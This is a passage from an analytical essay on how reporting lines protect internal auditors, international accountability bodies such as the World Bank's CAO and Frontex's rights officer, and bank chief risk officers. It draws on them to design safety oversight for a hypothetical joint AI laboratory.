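Rittenberg and Miller's book *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015) remains the best-known study of managers pressuring auditors. Miller's slides say the study used 23 interviews, a focus group and a quick survey of North American audit heads. *Internal pressures challenge internal auditors' objectivity* (Journal of Accountancy, 2015) gives the number surveyed as 494. Besides orders to change findings (about 55%) and to avoid high-risk areas (49%), the Wisconsin School of Business reports that nearly 32% had received orders to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody else.

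Miller's examples show how executives got around audit heads' reporting line to the board. After one audit head took an issue to the board against an executive's wishes, executives kept that person out of important meetings. In another case, an executive swayed the conclusion by giving the chief executive and the board a version of events before the audit head could present the results. A third audit head heard that they would lose future job opportunities if they carried on with an audit. One chief executive, on a lawyer's advice, refused to meet the audit head, to avoid having direct knowledge of the problem.

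The disputes could be ordinary. At a large consumer services company, a routine expense audit found that a newly promoted officer had been doctoring receipts and charging for personal items. The officer had contributed a lot to the company, and dismissal might have embarrassed the chief executive, which raised the question of whether the officer could keep the job. Some audit heads won their disputes. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the technology director of a major US retailer wanted key findings about weak technical controls removed from a report. The audit head managed to report them anyway and credited the quality of the audit work.

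Rittenberg writes that a strong relationship between the audit head and the committee chair was the best protection against pressure from management, but only where the committee was independent in practice. Some committees didn't want to hear bad news, and others looked independent on paper but were dominated by the chair or the chief executive. The invented laboratory could have the same problem if one powerful state led its council and wanted the model soonest.

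In the 2015 world survey, 38% of the affected audit heads said the pressure came from the chief executive, 25% named operations managers and 24% named the chief financial officer. Rittenberg writes that 87% named at least one of these three, and CFO magazine repeats the figure. The true share is probably lower, because 87 is the sum of the three percentages and respondents could name more than one source.

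Of the staff auditors who felt pressure, 44% named the internal audit department as a source, compared with 9% of audit heads. Rittenberg suggests that inexperienced staff may have raised trivial issues or explained them badly, in which case their superiors were only doing quality control. But the data would look the same if audit heads were passing on demands from the chief executive. Protecting the head of a safety authority may therefore do little for a tester whose finding the head wants to soften.

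### Why the two surveys disagree

About 55% of audit heads in the North American survey reported pressure over a finding, compared with 29% in the world survey. Rittenberg thinks the world survey corroborates the North American one, which seems generous given that difference.

Geography doesn't explain the difference, because 25% of North American auditors of all ranks reported such pressure in the world survey, close to the global figure. Refusals to answer also explain little of it. If every audit head who declined to answer were counted as pressured, the 29% would rise only to 34%.

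The difference in question wording probably explains much of the gap. The North American figure covers orders to "omit or modify" an important finding, while the world survey's figure covers orders to "suppress or significantly modify" a valid one. An audit head whose chief executive once insisted on gentler phrasing could answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

The rest of the difference may come from who chose to reply. The North American survey belonged to a project on political pressure, so audit heads who had experienced such pressure may have been more likely to take part. The world survey asked about pressure in the middle of more than 100 questions. The lower figure is therefore perhaps the safer estimate of serious interference, and the higher one a rough guide to how many audit heads have ever had to argue over a finding.

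Neither figure measures how much reporting to the board helps. Most North American audit heads reported functionally to a board or committee in 2015, so that reporting line doesn't prevent managers from pressing auditors over findings, though it may make them less likely to succeed. Both surveys also predate the 2024 standards by almost a decade, and the 2025 Pulse survey covers budgets, staff, audit plans and reporting lines but not pressure on findings.

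### When auditors fear the committee

An experiment in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) points to a different problem. In it, 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud in an organisation and reported their assessment either directly to the audit committee or to management. The level of fraud risk also varied. If reporting to the committee frees auditors to speak, those who did so should have given franker assessments.

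Norman and colleagues found that internal auditors saw more personal threats in reporting high risk to the audit committee than to management, and that those threats led them to give the committee lower risk assessments. They conclude that the committee can itself threaten the auditors' independence. They also tested decomposition, a technique in which auditors judge the parts of a fraud risk separately. It didn't bring the expected benefits or affect internal auditors as it does external ones.

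The finding is a problem for the case for direct reporting, because the auditors' fear arose when the risk was high. An overseer who is frank with the board about small problems but cautious about large ones reassures it when it most needs a warning. In the inequality from the previous section, the chance of punishment fell from 0.5 to 0.1 when a board took over the power of dismissal, but these auditors seem to have expected no such drop.

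The fear has several plausible causes. A committee meets the auditor only a few times a year and may overreact to a high rating that a manager would discuss calmly. If the rating proves wrong, the auditor has raised a false alarm in front of the people who authorise removals. Managers may also resent an auditor for taking bad news over their heads to the committee, in which case the threat would come from management.

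The experiment doesn't show that boards learn more when auditors report to management. Suppose an auditor rates a risk at 8 out of 10 and would report it as 8 to management but 6 to the committee. Under direct reporting, the committee sees the 6. If the auditor reports only to management, the committee sees whatever management passes on, which might be 8, 3 or nothing. Direct reporting leaves the committee worse informed only if management would pass on bad news more faithfully than the auditor. Managers who ask auditors to omit findings are unlikely to do that. Participants in an experiment also don't risk losing their real jobs, so the fear on either side could be stronger or weaker in a real dispute.

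Other research is more favourable to having auditors report to the audit committee. The accounting researcher James surveyed bank lending officers in 2003 and found that they had more confidence in auditors' ability to prevent fraudulent accounts when the auditors reported to the committee rather than to senior management. But the survey measured outsiders' trust, and lenders who see only the organisation chart can't tell whether the auditors softened a report. In 2016 Abbott and co-authors measured results more directly. They linked better financial reporting to internal audit functions that were both competent and independent of management, and found that neither quality was enough without the other. The link need not be causal, since well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors, give them independence and keep honest accounts.

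These studies can all be right, because an independent audit function could improve a company's accounts in most years even if its auditors still softened their worst news. The remedy would then be to change how the board receives bad news. Miller advises audit heads to get to know directors outside formal meetings, and regular private sessions should make an alarming report seem less exceptional. A council could go further and decide its response in advance, for instance by promising that a high risk rating would trigger a second technical review and never count against the person who gave it.

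## Oversight bodies that report directly to a board of states

Unlike an audit committee, which usually consists of outside directors, the council of a joint AI laboratory would be made up of states, each with its own reasons for wanting a model released or held back. Several international organisations already have overseers who report directly to a board of states rather than to management. The World Bank Group has some of the longest experience with such overseers. Its main parts are the World Bank, which lends to governments, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in private companies, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), which insures investments. One president heads all three, under boards of executive directors who represent the member states.

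### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank's executive directors created the Inspection Panel in 1993 to investigate complaints from people who believe a Bank project has harmed them because the Bank broke its own policies. A March 2025 resolution (World Bank, 2025) sets the Panel's current rules and keeps the membership rules from the previous resolution (World Bank, 2020).

The president nominates the Panel's three members after consulting the executive directors, who then appoint them. Each member serves a single five-year term. Only the executive directors can remove a member, and only for cause. They also set the pay of members who work full time, on the president's recommendation. Management therefore has most of its influence at the nomination stage, since the president cannot later press members to be lenient by threatening to withhold reappointment.

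Members can never work for the World Bank Group after they leave the Panel. In the inequality used earlier, an overseer on a protected term stayed silent because objecting would have lost them a later job with management. The Panel's rule removes that job for every member, whatever they find, so management can't use it to reward or punish them, and members have no reason to shape their findings to get it. The rule also works without proof that anyone exchanged favours.

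Despite the ban, a former member might still hope for work at another development bank or with a borrowing government, where the Bank's good opinion could help. The ban may also leave room for consultancy, since it says only that members may not be "employed" by the group after they leave. By contrast, the rule that former staff must wait two years before joining the Panel expressly counts consultants as staff. Read literally, the ban also covers jobs in the group's other watchdogs, where there is much less reason to worry about management's favour.

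A lifetime ban probably suits people near the end of their careers better than a specialist of 35, especially in a field with few employers. A joint AI laboratory that copied the rule might have to offer its overseers a pension or several years' pay after they leave, or it would struggle to recruit anyone who understood the models.

### Disputes over what the Panel may investigate

The Panel needs authorisation from the executive directors to open an investigation. When it recommends one, they must authorise it without judging the merits of the complaint. They may discuss only a few technical criteria, such as whether at least two people complained and whether the complainants had first raised the matter with management. This prevents management from defeating a complaint on its merits before anyone has looked at the evidence, but eligibility can still be challenged.

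The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) describes two recent cases in which management challenged the Panel's reading of its mandate and the dispute reached the Board. One concerned a complaint about effects across a border. In the other, the complainants had not communicated with management within the required time. Management may have had a good point about the deadline, since the Panel has to follow its rules too. The Task Force also notes that the Board can direct the Panel on how to interpret its mandate and has done so, which means that Panel members can lose a case even when they are safe from dismissal.

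The member states also have some control over the Panel. The Panel has access to all relevant staff and records, but it must consult the executive director who represents the borrowing country before it recommends an investigation and during one. It also needs that country's consent to inspect anything on its territory. A laboratory with computing centres in several countries could face the same difficulty if its safety authority needed a host state's permission to enter one.

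The Panel reports on whether the Bank complied with its policies, but it has no mandate to recommend remedies. Management has six weeks to respond with an action plan, which the executive directors approve. The equivalent body for IFC and MIGA, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), has wider powers.

| | Inspection Panel | CAO since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | Executive directors authorise it | CAO decides, and the board can review the decision |
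| Recommending remedies | No | Yes |
| Monitoring management's action plan | In limited circumstances | Yes |
| Budget, fiscal year 2026 | $5.4 million | $15.2 million |
| Staff | 10, plus 2 shared | 43 |
| Open cases | 10 | 46 |

CAO's figures also cover mediation and advice, which partly explains the difference in size. Both bodies have larger budgets than any of their four counterparts at regional development banks, whose budgets the Task Force puts at between $0.9 million and $4.4 million. A lack of money therefore doesn't seem to be the two bodies' main problem.

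### The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman before and after 2021

CAO reported to the World Bank Group's president from its creation in 1999 until 2021. This was a poor arrangement for an overseer of IFC and MIGA, since the president headed both. The IFC/MIGA External Review Team's *External Review of IFC/MIGA E&S Accountability, including CAO’s Role and Effectiveness* (2020) found that IFC often disagreed with CAO's findings and, when it did, took no action to correct the failures CAO had identified. The hostility also slowed investigations and hindered the flow of information. According to the Center for Global Development, which summarised the review, IFC staff often didn't feel compelled to carry out CAO's recommendations, and complainants had little recourse when IFC ignored the recommendations.

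The reviewers didn't blame IFC alone. Its staff and clients thought CAO had sometimes made questionable judgements about risk, and the policies left ample room for honest disagreement. The reviewers recommended that CAO report to the boards instead, so that the president would no longer have a conflict of interest. IFC announced a new policy along those lines, which took effect in July 2021.

Management seems to have become more responsive after that. CAO's annual report (2025) says that IFC adopted 88% of CAO's compliance recommendations in its action plans and that CAO had cleared its backlog of cases. In March 2026 the Task Force judged CAO generally effective and found that many of its cases had led to remedial action. It also found that CAO and IFC management still disagreed significantly over some findings and action plans.

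This is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of direct reporting, but other things changed at the same time. The 2021 policy also introduced new timelines, and the 2020 review may have embarrassed IFC into improving. No comparable adoption rate exists for the years when CAO reported to the president. Adopting a recommendation is also easier than carrying it out, and CAO may have learned to recommend what IFC would accept. The Task Force based its assessment on interviews and a sample of cases, only five of which were CAO's.

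### When the board rejected CAO's finding

Three months after the Task Force's draft, a dispute over small loans in Cambodia tested the new reporting line much harder. Borrowers had complained to CAO in early 2022 about six lenders that IFC had financed, and in June 2023 CAO decided that the complaint deserved an investigation. According to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026), IFC management tried to stop the investigation, arguing that the projects fell outside CAO's mandate. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia* (2023) reported that the Board gave itself extra time, until 28 July, to uphold or overturn CAO's decision. Management eventually withdrew its objections.

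In October 2025, CAO sent the Board a 142-page report, which concluded that IFC had broken its own sustainability policy when it vetted and supervised the lenders, and that borrowers had suffered as a result. Management returned to its argument about the mandate, this time claiming that the policies CAO relied on didn't apply to microfinance. In its own report, management also stressed the programme's benefits, which included helping about 400,000 small businesses a year to get finance (IFC, 2026).

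This time the Board sided with management. In a statement published by IFC (2026) on 24 June, it said there had been "no policy noncompliance". The Board nevertheless approved a plan to help the 18 complainants, such as by restructuring their loans, and asked CAO to monitor it. The next day, CAO's head, Ferretti (2026), announced in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* that she would step down following the decision. On 6 July, CAO (2026) announced that the Board had directed it to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance and to take no new ones. CAO listed nine related cases in Cambodia and one in Rwanda.

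The Board was entitled to decide what its policies meant. If CAO's reading were always final, CAO could extend the rules to matters that the member states had never agreed to regulate. The timing is harder to defend, because the Board let the investigation run for more than two years before it rejected CAO's reading, and then suspended the other cases before it had settled how the policy should treat microfinance in future. Advocates for affected communities argue in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) that microfinance experts reject management's interpretation of the policy.

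Even so, the new reporting line did more for these complainants than the old one might have. Before 2021, IFC commonly did nothing when it disagreed with CAO. In 2026 management had to answer to the Board, the Board had to take a public position, and 18 people received an offer of help even though CAO's finding was rejected. But the new line couldn't make the Board neutral. Executive directors oversee IFC's investments, so they have their own reasons to dislike a finding that IFC supervised those investments badly, and ICIJ describes microlending as a top priority for the Bank's leadership.

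A board can make an overseer less willing to object by failing to act on objections, even if it threatens no one's job. In the earlier inequality, the overseer valued objecting at 30 and lost 20 by objecting when a board controlled dismissal. Suppose that 10 of the 30 comes from a clear conscience and the other 20 counts only if the board acts on the objection. If the overseer thinks there is a 40% chance that the board will act, objecting is worth 18, which is less than the 20 lost, so the overseer stays silent. These numbers are invented, but a future head of CAO could reasonably wonder whether another four-year case would be worth the effort.

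### Control over publication and mandates

A board can also delay a report that embarrasses it. ICIJ reported in 2025 that IFC's board had held back a damning CAO report on a rubber company in Liberia for more than a year. The Intercept alleged that IFC management had interfered with CAO's investigation of Bridge International Academies, a chain of private schools in Africa with problems that included alleged child sexual abuse. According to ICIJ, the law firm Freshfields found no "intent to obstruct or frustrate" CAO but concluded that IFC could have cooperated more promptly and rigorously. Devex's *Pressure mounts on IFC to release report on Bridge sexual abuse case* describes how campaigners took IFC's refusal to publish the full Freshfields report to an independent appeals panel. Without the full report, outsiders have trouble judging the strength of the evidence for the firm's conclusion.

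The boards can also reorganise the overseers. In June 2026, two weeks before the Cambodia decision, they approved a merger of the Inspection Panel, a dispute resolution service and CAO into one body. The World Bank (2026) promised that the new body would be independent of management and report directly to the boards, which would choose its head. But the boards approved the merger before anyone had written its policy framework. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) links the merger to the president's effort to streamline the Bank. The Task Force had found no crisis in any of the three existing bodies.

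Merging overseers may make complaints simpler, especially where the World Bank and IFC finance the same project. For a hydropower project in Bhutan, the Board chose the Panel as the only route for complaints and gave complainants the longer period that CAO would have allowed. The Task Force describes this as a one-off solution, while the campaigners in TriplePundit object that it denied local people access to CAO. Their objection is reasonable, because CAO can recommend remedies and the Panel can't. A single body would remove the need to choose between overseers, but if a board weakened that body's mandate, it would weaken all internal oversight of this kind at once. For the time being, the Panel's chair, Ibrahim Pam, also runs CAO (Dabang, 2026, *Nigeria’s Ibrahim Pam Named Acting Head Of World Bank Accountability Office*).

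### Obstruction at Frontex

Management can also obstruct an oversight body's work without changing its reporting line, as happened at Frontex, the EU's border agency. Frontex's fundamental rights officer checks whether its operations respect migrants' rights. Regulation 2019/1896 makes the officer report directly to a management board of member states' representatives and two members from the European Commission. The board appoints the officer from a list of three candidates. The officer selects their own staff and has a right to all information about fundamental rights in the agency's activities.

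Frontex's executive director at the time, Fabrice Leggeri, still controlled much of the recruitment and the flow of information. The regulation required the agency to have at least 40 fundamental rights monitors by 5 December 2020, but it had none in post by then. In November 2019 the agency had advertised the fundamental rights officer's job without the board's approval, and it withdrew the advertisement after the Commission objected. In July 2021 a working group of the European Parliament criticised Leggeri for the delay in recruiting monitors and found that the agency had repeatedly failed to act on internal warnings about rights violations.

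The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, completed a more damaging investigation in February 2022. It found that managers had kept operational information from the officer and excluded them from handling some reports of serious incidents, including possible illegal returns of migrants at the Greek border. It also found that Frontex had withdrawn a surveillance aircraft partly to avoid recording such incidents. Leggeri denied wrongdoing and resigned that April. The officer reported directly to the board throughout, but only an outside investigator with powers to search offices and question staff established how far the obstruction went.

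The officer's position and access improved afterwards, and the agency recruited its full number of monitors. But under the regulation, the executive director decides whether to suspend operations and only has to consult the officer. In 2023 the new officer, Jonas Grimheden, recommended that Frontex suspend its operations in Greece, but the new executive director, Hans Leijtens, continued them. In February 2024, after an inquiry into a shipwreck off Greece, the European Ombudsman found that Frontex still didn't involve its monitors enough in decisions about emergencies at sea.

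Frontex's board may also have given the officer weak support because many of its members come from national border services. When the officer reported possible abuses by a country's border guards, that country had a seat on the board that received the report. States in a joint AI laboratory could have a similar conflict of interest if their agencies were waiting to use the model under review.

### An evaluator with no power over current decisions

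The Independent Evaluation Office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) avoids some of these conflicts because it mostly studies decisions that the IMF has already taken. The IMF's executive board created the office in 2001 and appoints its director for a single six-year term, which the board may end at any time. The director can't join the regular staff afterwards. The office's terms of reference prohibit it from interfering with current operations, including lending programmes.

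The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office has criticised the IMF harshly. In 2011 it blamed groupthink, among other things, for the IMF's failure to warn of the 2008 financial crisis. Such a report hurts management's reputation but doesn't delay a loan, so management has less reason to obstruct it. A laboratory could use a similar evaluator to find out why its safety authority had missed a hazard, but it couldn't use one to stop a dangerous training run.

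### Between board meetings

The executive directors of the World Bank and the IMF work full time at headquarters, so they can respond to a dispute fairly quickly. Frontex's board members have other jobs and meet only periodically, as the invented laboratory's council would. Suppose this council meets every 13 weeks and an eight-week training run starts the day after a meeting. If the director-general withholds the test logs, the run will finish five weeks before the safety authority can complain to the council in person.

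A part-time council can protect the authority between sessions through decisions made in advance. It can fix the head's term and pay, approve the budget for several years, give the authority's staff their own access to the computer systems, and forbid a run from starting until the authority has received the logs. But it can't easily notice that a manager has stopped inviting the authority to meetings, or judge whether a post has stayed vacant for six months because of obstruction or a shortage of candidates.

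The council could let a small committee settle urgent disputes within two days. The committee would need its own technical adviser, or it would depend on the director-general's staff to explain what was at stake. The committee would also be easier to win over than the full council, particularly if the state that most wanted the model held one of its three seats. The council could reduce that risk by letting the committee uphold a halt but not lift one, so any run the authority had stopped would remain halted until all the states had met.

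## Bank risk officers who report to both the chief executive and the board

A board that meets a few times a year can review decisions but can't take part in them as they're made. Banks have dealt with this by having the chief risk officer (CRO) report to both the chief executive and the board. The CRO measures and limits the risks a bank takes, which can mean refusing a trade the same afternoon it's proposed. Since the financial crisis of 2008, regulators have generally wanted the CRO to be close enough to the chief executive to influence decisions, and able to go to the board when the chief executive is the problem.

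### Risk chiefs before 2008

*Reporting for duty*, a 2008 article by Davies, says that chief risk officers at the large US banks traditionally reported to the operating chief, the finance chief or the president. A warning had to get past an executive with other priorities before it reached the chief executive and then the board. A finance chief who wanted good quarterly earnings, for example, had little reason to quickly pass on a warning that could hurt them.

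By mid-2008 Bank of America, Citi, JP Morgan, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley had moved the chief risk officer (CRO) up to report to the chief executive. The change came too late to help Lehman, which went bankrupt that September, and might not have helped much even if made earlier. Goldman Sachs had lost much less on subprime mortgages than most of its rivals, although its head of risk still reported to the finance chief. The CRO of another global bank, who reported to the finance director, told Davies that the reporting line was "largely irrelevant" as long as the CRO sat on the management board. One bank's success is weak evidence, and CROs have some interest in defending their own position, but a CRO's rank probably matters as well as the reporting line.

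Reporting to the chief executive protects a chief risk officer (CRO) only from the executives below. Reformers therefore added a line to the board, but most kept the line to management as well. An auditor mainly examines work after it is done, whereas a CRO helps to set limits and judge new products beforehand. In his 2009 review of British banks, commissioned by the UK government, Sir David Walker recommended that the CRO take part in risk decisions at the highest level, report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive or finance director, and be removable only with the board's agreement.

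Reformers could also argue that chief executives should answer for risk. Davies cites the Institute of International Finance, an association of banks, which held that senior management, particularly the chief executive, was ultimately responsible for adequate risk management, under the board's oversight. A chief executive with no authority over the risk officer could more easily treat risk as someone else's responsibility.

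### Four sets of rules

The US Federal Reserve's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) is the most explicit about dual reporting. At bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with assets of $100 billion or more, the chief risk officer (CRO) "must report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". The Code of Federal Regulations has the same requirement for companies with assets between $50 billion and $100 billion. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) also requires the risk committee to receive the CRO's reports at least quarterly.

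*Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), issued by the Basel Committee of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, does not specify whom the chief risk officer must formally report to, but is stricter about who controls the officer's job. Under the *Prudential Supervision* title of the EU's 2013 banking directive, the head of risk cannot be removed without prior approval from the "management body in its supervisory function", meaning the non-executive directors or a supervisory board. The European Banking Authority notes that the risk function must also be able to report to that body independently of senior management. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, set its rules in *Circular 2017/1 Corporate Governance* (2016), which took effect in July 2017.

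| | Federal Reserve | Basel Committee | EU | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line to the board | Reports to the risk committee | Has direct access, including without executives present | Can report directly to the non-executives | Has direct access; reports at least once a year |
| Line to management | Reports to the chief executive | Varies by bank | Varies by bank | Sits on the executive board at systemically important banks |
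| Appointment | Company must appoint a CRO; rule names no decision-maker | Board or risk committee approves | Not covered in the article on risk heads | Board decides |
| Removal | No rule | Board or risk committee approves; bank discloses the removal and discusses the reasons with its supervisor | Non-executives approve beforehand | Board decides |
| Pay | Must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | Board or risk committee approves | Non-executives or their pay committee oversee it | Must not create conflicts of interest |

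The Federal Reserve's rule makes the CRO report to both the chief executive and the board but doesn't specify which of them can dismiss the CRO. A chief executive could comply with it and still keep the sole power to hire and fire the CRO. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, closed this gap for the larger ones. The OCC's guidelines (2014) require the board or its risk committee to approve the CRO's appointment, removal and pay. Risk staff must also tell the board about any significant disagreement with the chief executive over a risk.

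None of these rules gives the CRO a fixed term or limits the grounds for dismissal. The non-executives of a European bank can approve a removal just because they are tired of the CRO's objections. The Basel Committee's disclosure requirement makes a dismissal more awkward, but a bank might satisfy it with a press release saying that the CRO wishes to pursue other opportunities. Discussing the dismissal with the supervisor is probably a stronger safeguard, since the supervisor can also ask the CRO what happened. Even this isn't binding everywhere, since each country applies the principles as its authorities see fit, according to the Financial Stability Institute's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023).

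### Changes in 2025 and 2026

US authorities have begun to narrow the stronger rules. In December 2025, the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for its guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets. That would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The OCC wants to reduce the burden on banks and concentrate on those that pose the greatest risk. It could still apply the guidelines to a smaller bank that was highly complex or unusually risky, but most of the other 30 would no longer be required to have their boards approve the CRO's removal and pay. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 13 November, includes no final version of the proposal.

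The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, also retreated. In March 2025 it withdrew the governance standards it had proposed in 2023 for the banks it supervises with more than $10 billion in assets. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC directed examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A poor reporting line is not a financial risk in itself, so examiners may find it harder to insist on a better one before the bank loses money.

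The Federal Reserve's dual-reporting rule seems to have remained in place so far, as the Fed's *Regulatory Developments* (2026) lists no change to it between November 2025 and May 2026. However, the Fed plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply, according to Berry's *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (2026). On 1 December, its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, testified that it was developing a proposal to index fixed-dollar thresholds in its rules every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

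An analyst quoted by Banking Dive estimated that indexing the $100 billion threshold to economic growth could raise it to about $140 billion or $150 billion. That alone wouldn't release any company from dual reporting, because the same requirement starts at $50 billion. The lower threshold matters more for CROs, and the same percentage increase would raise it to $70 billion or $75 billion.

The EU's 2024 directive, which member states had to apply from January 2026, extends the risk head's protection against removal to the heads of compliance and internal audit. Clifford Chance's *CRD6 new EU rules for bank senior managers and governance* (2024) describes another part of the directive, a revised framework for assessing whether directors and other key officers are suitable for their posts. The European Commission was concerned that some supervisors didn't properly identify these officers and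 so never assessed them.

### A disputed limit under dual reporting

Suppose a bank follows the Federal Reserve's rule and nothing stricter. It limits its potential loss on any one trading client to $100 million, and a market move raises its potential loss on one client to $160 million.

The risk analysts who prepare the morning report and the traders who deal with the client are the first to hear of a problem with a client's position. The analysts tell the trading division's risk officer, who asks the traders to collect more collateral or reduce the position. The head of trading objects that the client would leave for a rival and asks for a temporary exception. If the divisional risk officer agrees, the chief risk officer may never hear about the dispute.

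If the CRO does hear of the exception and refuses it, the head of trading can appeal to the chief executive. Who wins depends on the bank's own policies, because the Federal Reserve's rule doesn't settle it. Those policies may let the chief executive make exceptions within the overall level of risk the board has approved, perhaps through an executive committee on which the CRO has one of eight votes. Suppose the chief executive grants the client 30 days.

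The board learns of this when the CRO reports it. The CRO has a duty to report emerging risks to the risk committee, but the rule sets no deadline in days. If the committee has just met, the next routine report could be 12 weeks away, and by then the chief executive could have renewed the exception twice. The CRO could phone the committee's chair that evening, and the committee could overrule the chief executive. But the CRO would then be questioning the chief executive's judgement over a breach the client might correct the next morning, and a CRO can't do that often and still work with the chief executive.

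At the end of the year, the chief executive proposes a bonus of $800,000 for the chief risk officer instead of the usual $1 million, citing poor cooperation with the trading division. The directors who approve it see a slightly smaller figure with a plausible reason. They would have difficulty proving that the cut was inconsistent with "an objective assessment of the risks".

The OCC's guidelines would help because they require risk staff to tell the board when they significantly disagree with the chief executive. The CRO would then be following a rule by calling the chair, which is easier than deciding to go over the chief executive's head. A joint AI laboratory could easily adopt the same rule. Any dispute between its safety authority and its director-general over a training run would automatically go to the council, with evidence from both.

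### Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo, a large US bank, the problem was in the reporting lines below the chief risk officer. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not requested, and the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for such practices over five years. Its independent directors commissioned an investigation with the law firm Shearman & Sterling and published the report in April 2017.

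The investigators found that risk officers in the bank's divisions answered to the heads of the businesses they checked. In the division that ran the branches, the risk officer reported to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and had only a secondary line to the group's chief risk officer. The chief risk officer had limited authority over the people best placed to see the problem and had to rely largely on persuasion. Tolstedt resisted scrutiny from outside the division. In May 2015 a presentation to the board's risk committee mentioned only about 230 dismissals, and the directors learned the full number from the bank's settlements with the authorities in September 2016.

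The reporting line was therefore the main failure, but the Federal Reserve's rule doesn't cover the level at which it failed. The rule has applied to the group's CRO since January 2015 and lets the bank set the reporting lines of its divisions' risk officers. A braver risk officer in the branch division would still have had to report their own boss to a CRO who had little power to protect them. But the bank's board dismissed the division's risk officer for cause in 2017, so it evidently thought the person had failed too.

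The board was also partly responsible for the failure. The investigators thought it should have centralised the risk function sooner, and their report is unlikely to overstate the directors' faults, since the directors commissioned it. The Federal Reserve was harsher, and in February 2018 it issued an order barring the bank from growing until it improved its governance and controls. It lifted the limit on growth in June 2025 and ended the order in March 2026, according to Regulatory Report.

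JPMorgan Chase had a similar problem in 2012, when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy. It had both a CRO and a board risk committee at the time, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. The London-based operation behind the loss also had its own CRO and risk staff. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told the US Senate that the operation had misinformed senior management.

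### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's risk chief, Lara Warner, had the formal standing that reformers wanted. The Swiss circular gave her a seat on the executive board and made the board of directors responsible for her appointment and removal. In July 2020 the bank combined two posts, adding compliance to her duties (Nicodemus, 2020). Management hoped to make controls more effective, remove duplication and save money, according to finews.asia's *Large Gaps in Swiss Risk Management Practice*.

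In March 2021 the investment firm Archegos defaulted, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. Warner left the following month, and the bank separated risk and compliance again. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for a special committee of the board and reported in July 2021.

It found no fraud. Staff in both the trading business and the risk function had the information they needed but didn't act on it urgently. In 2020, Archegos had exceeded a limit on its potential exposure more than tenfold. In March 2021, while the bank waited for Archegos to accept stricter terms, it paid Archegos $2.4 billion in margin, the money the two sides exchange as the value of their positions changes. The bank had earned only about $16 million from Archegos the previous year.

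The risk function was also too close to the business. The first team to check the client's risk was part of the trading business, and its head had come from sales. The CRO's staff worked outside the business and knew about the breaches, but they too were reluctant to challenge the traders or escalate the matter. The bank's most senior executives learned how serious the position was only in the week of the default.

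People failed here more clearly than the formal reporting line did. Warner could have gone to the board at any time, but she couldn't report an exposure that her own staff hadn't brought to her. The board shares the blame, however. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) found that serious deficiencies in risk management played a role in almost all of Credit Suisse's problem cases, and it placed responsibility for the bank's organisation on its board and management. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA recorded 382 points for the bank to correct and classed 113 of them as high-risk or critical. After that many warnings, the board had reason to check whether its risk staff were willing to challenge the business.

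Daniel Bühr, a Swiss lawyer who has long criticised banks' risk controls, blames the design of the CRO's role. He told finews.asia that a CRO who belongs to management has no independence, because they share its pay and incentives, and that combining risk with compliance compromises compliance too. FINMA found that bonuses at Credit Suisse stayed high even in years of large losses, which supports his concern about incentives. But Archegos is a poor test of his argument, because much of the reluctance to object was among staff several levels below the executive board.

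### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. It had invested much of their money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months while rates were rising, from April 2022, when the previous one gave up the role, until around the end of the year.

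The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure found that the board hadn't held managers accountable for the bank's risks, and that senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. When the bank's models showed that it was breaching its limits on interest-rate risk, managers changed the models' assumptions but not the bank's bond holdings.

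The bank had no CRO for most of 2022, so it's hard to blame the design of the reporting line. The board should have filled the role, if necessary with a temporary appointment. Its risk committee was active, meeting 18 times that year, compared with seven in 2021. But without a CRO, the committee probably depended more on the executives who had built up the position.

The vacancy can't explain the whole failure either. The bank bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, while it still had a CRO. A successor in the spring of 2022 would have inherited them, and could at best have persuaded the bank to hedge its risk or raise money earlier.

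The Federal Reserve's rule requires such a company to appoint a chief risk officer but sets no deadline for replacing one. A laboratory could forbid new training runs while its safety authority had no head, but then everyone would rush to approve the first acceptable candidate. Having a deputy automatically take over the full powers of the post would be safer.

### The case for a seat among the executives

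A risk officer outside the executive team may learn of decisions too late, as may a safety authority that answers only to a part-time council. Carl-Johan Granvik, then chief risk officer of the Nordic bank Nordea, told Davies that his place in executive management let him attend all essential meetings. He thought it would have been harder to make his case day to day if he had reported to someone two or three ranks below the chief executive.

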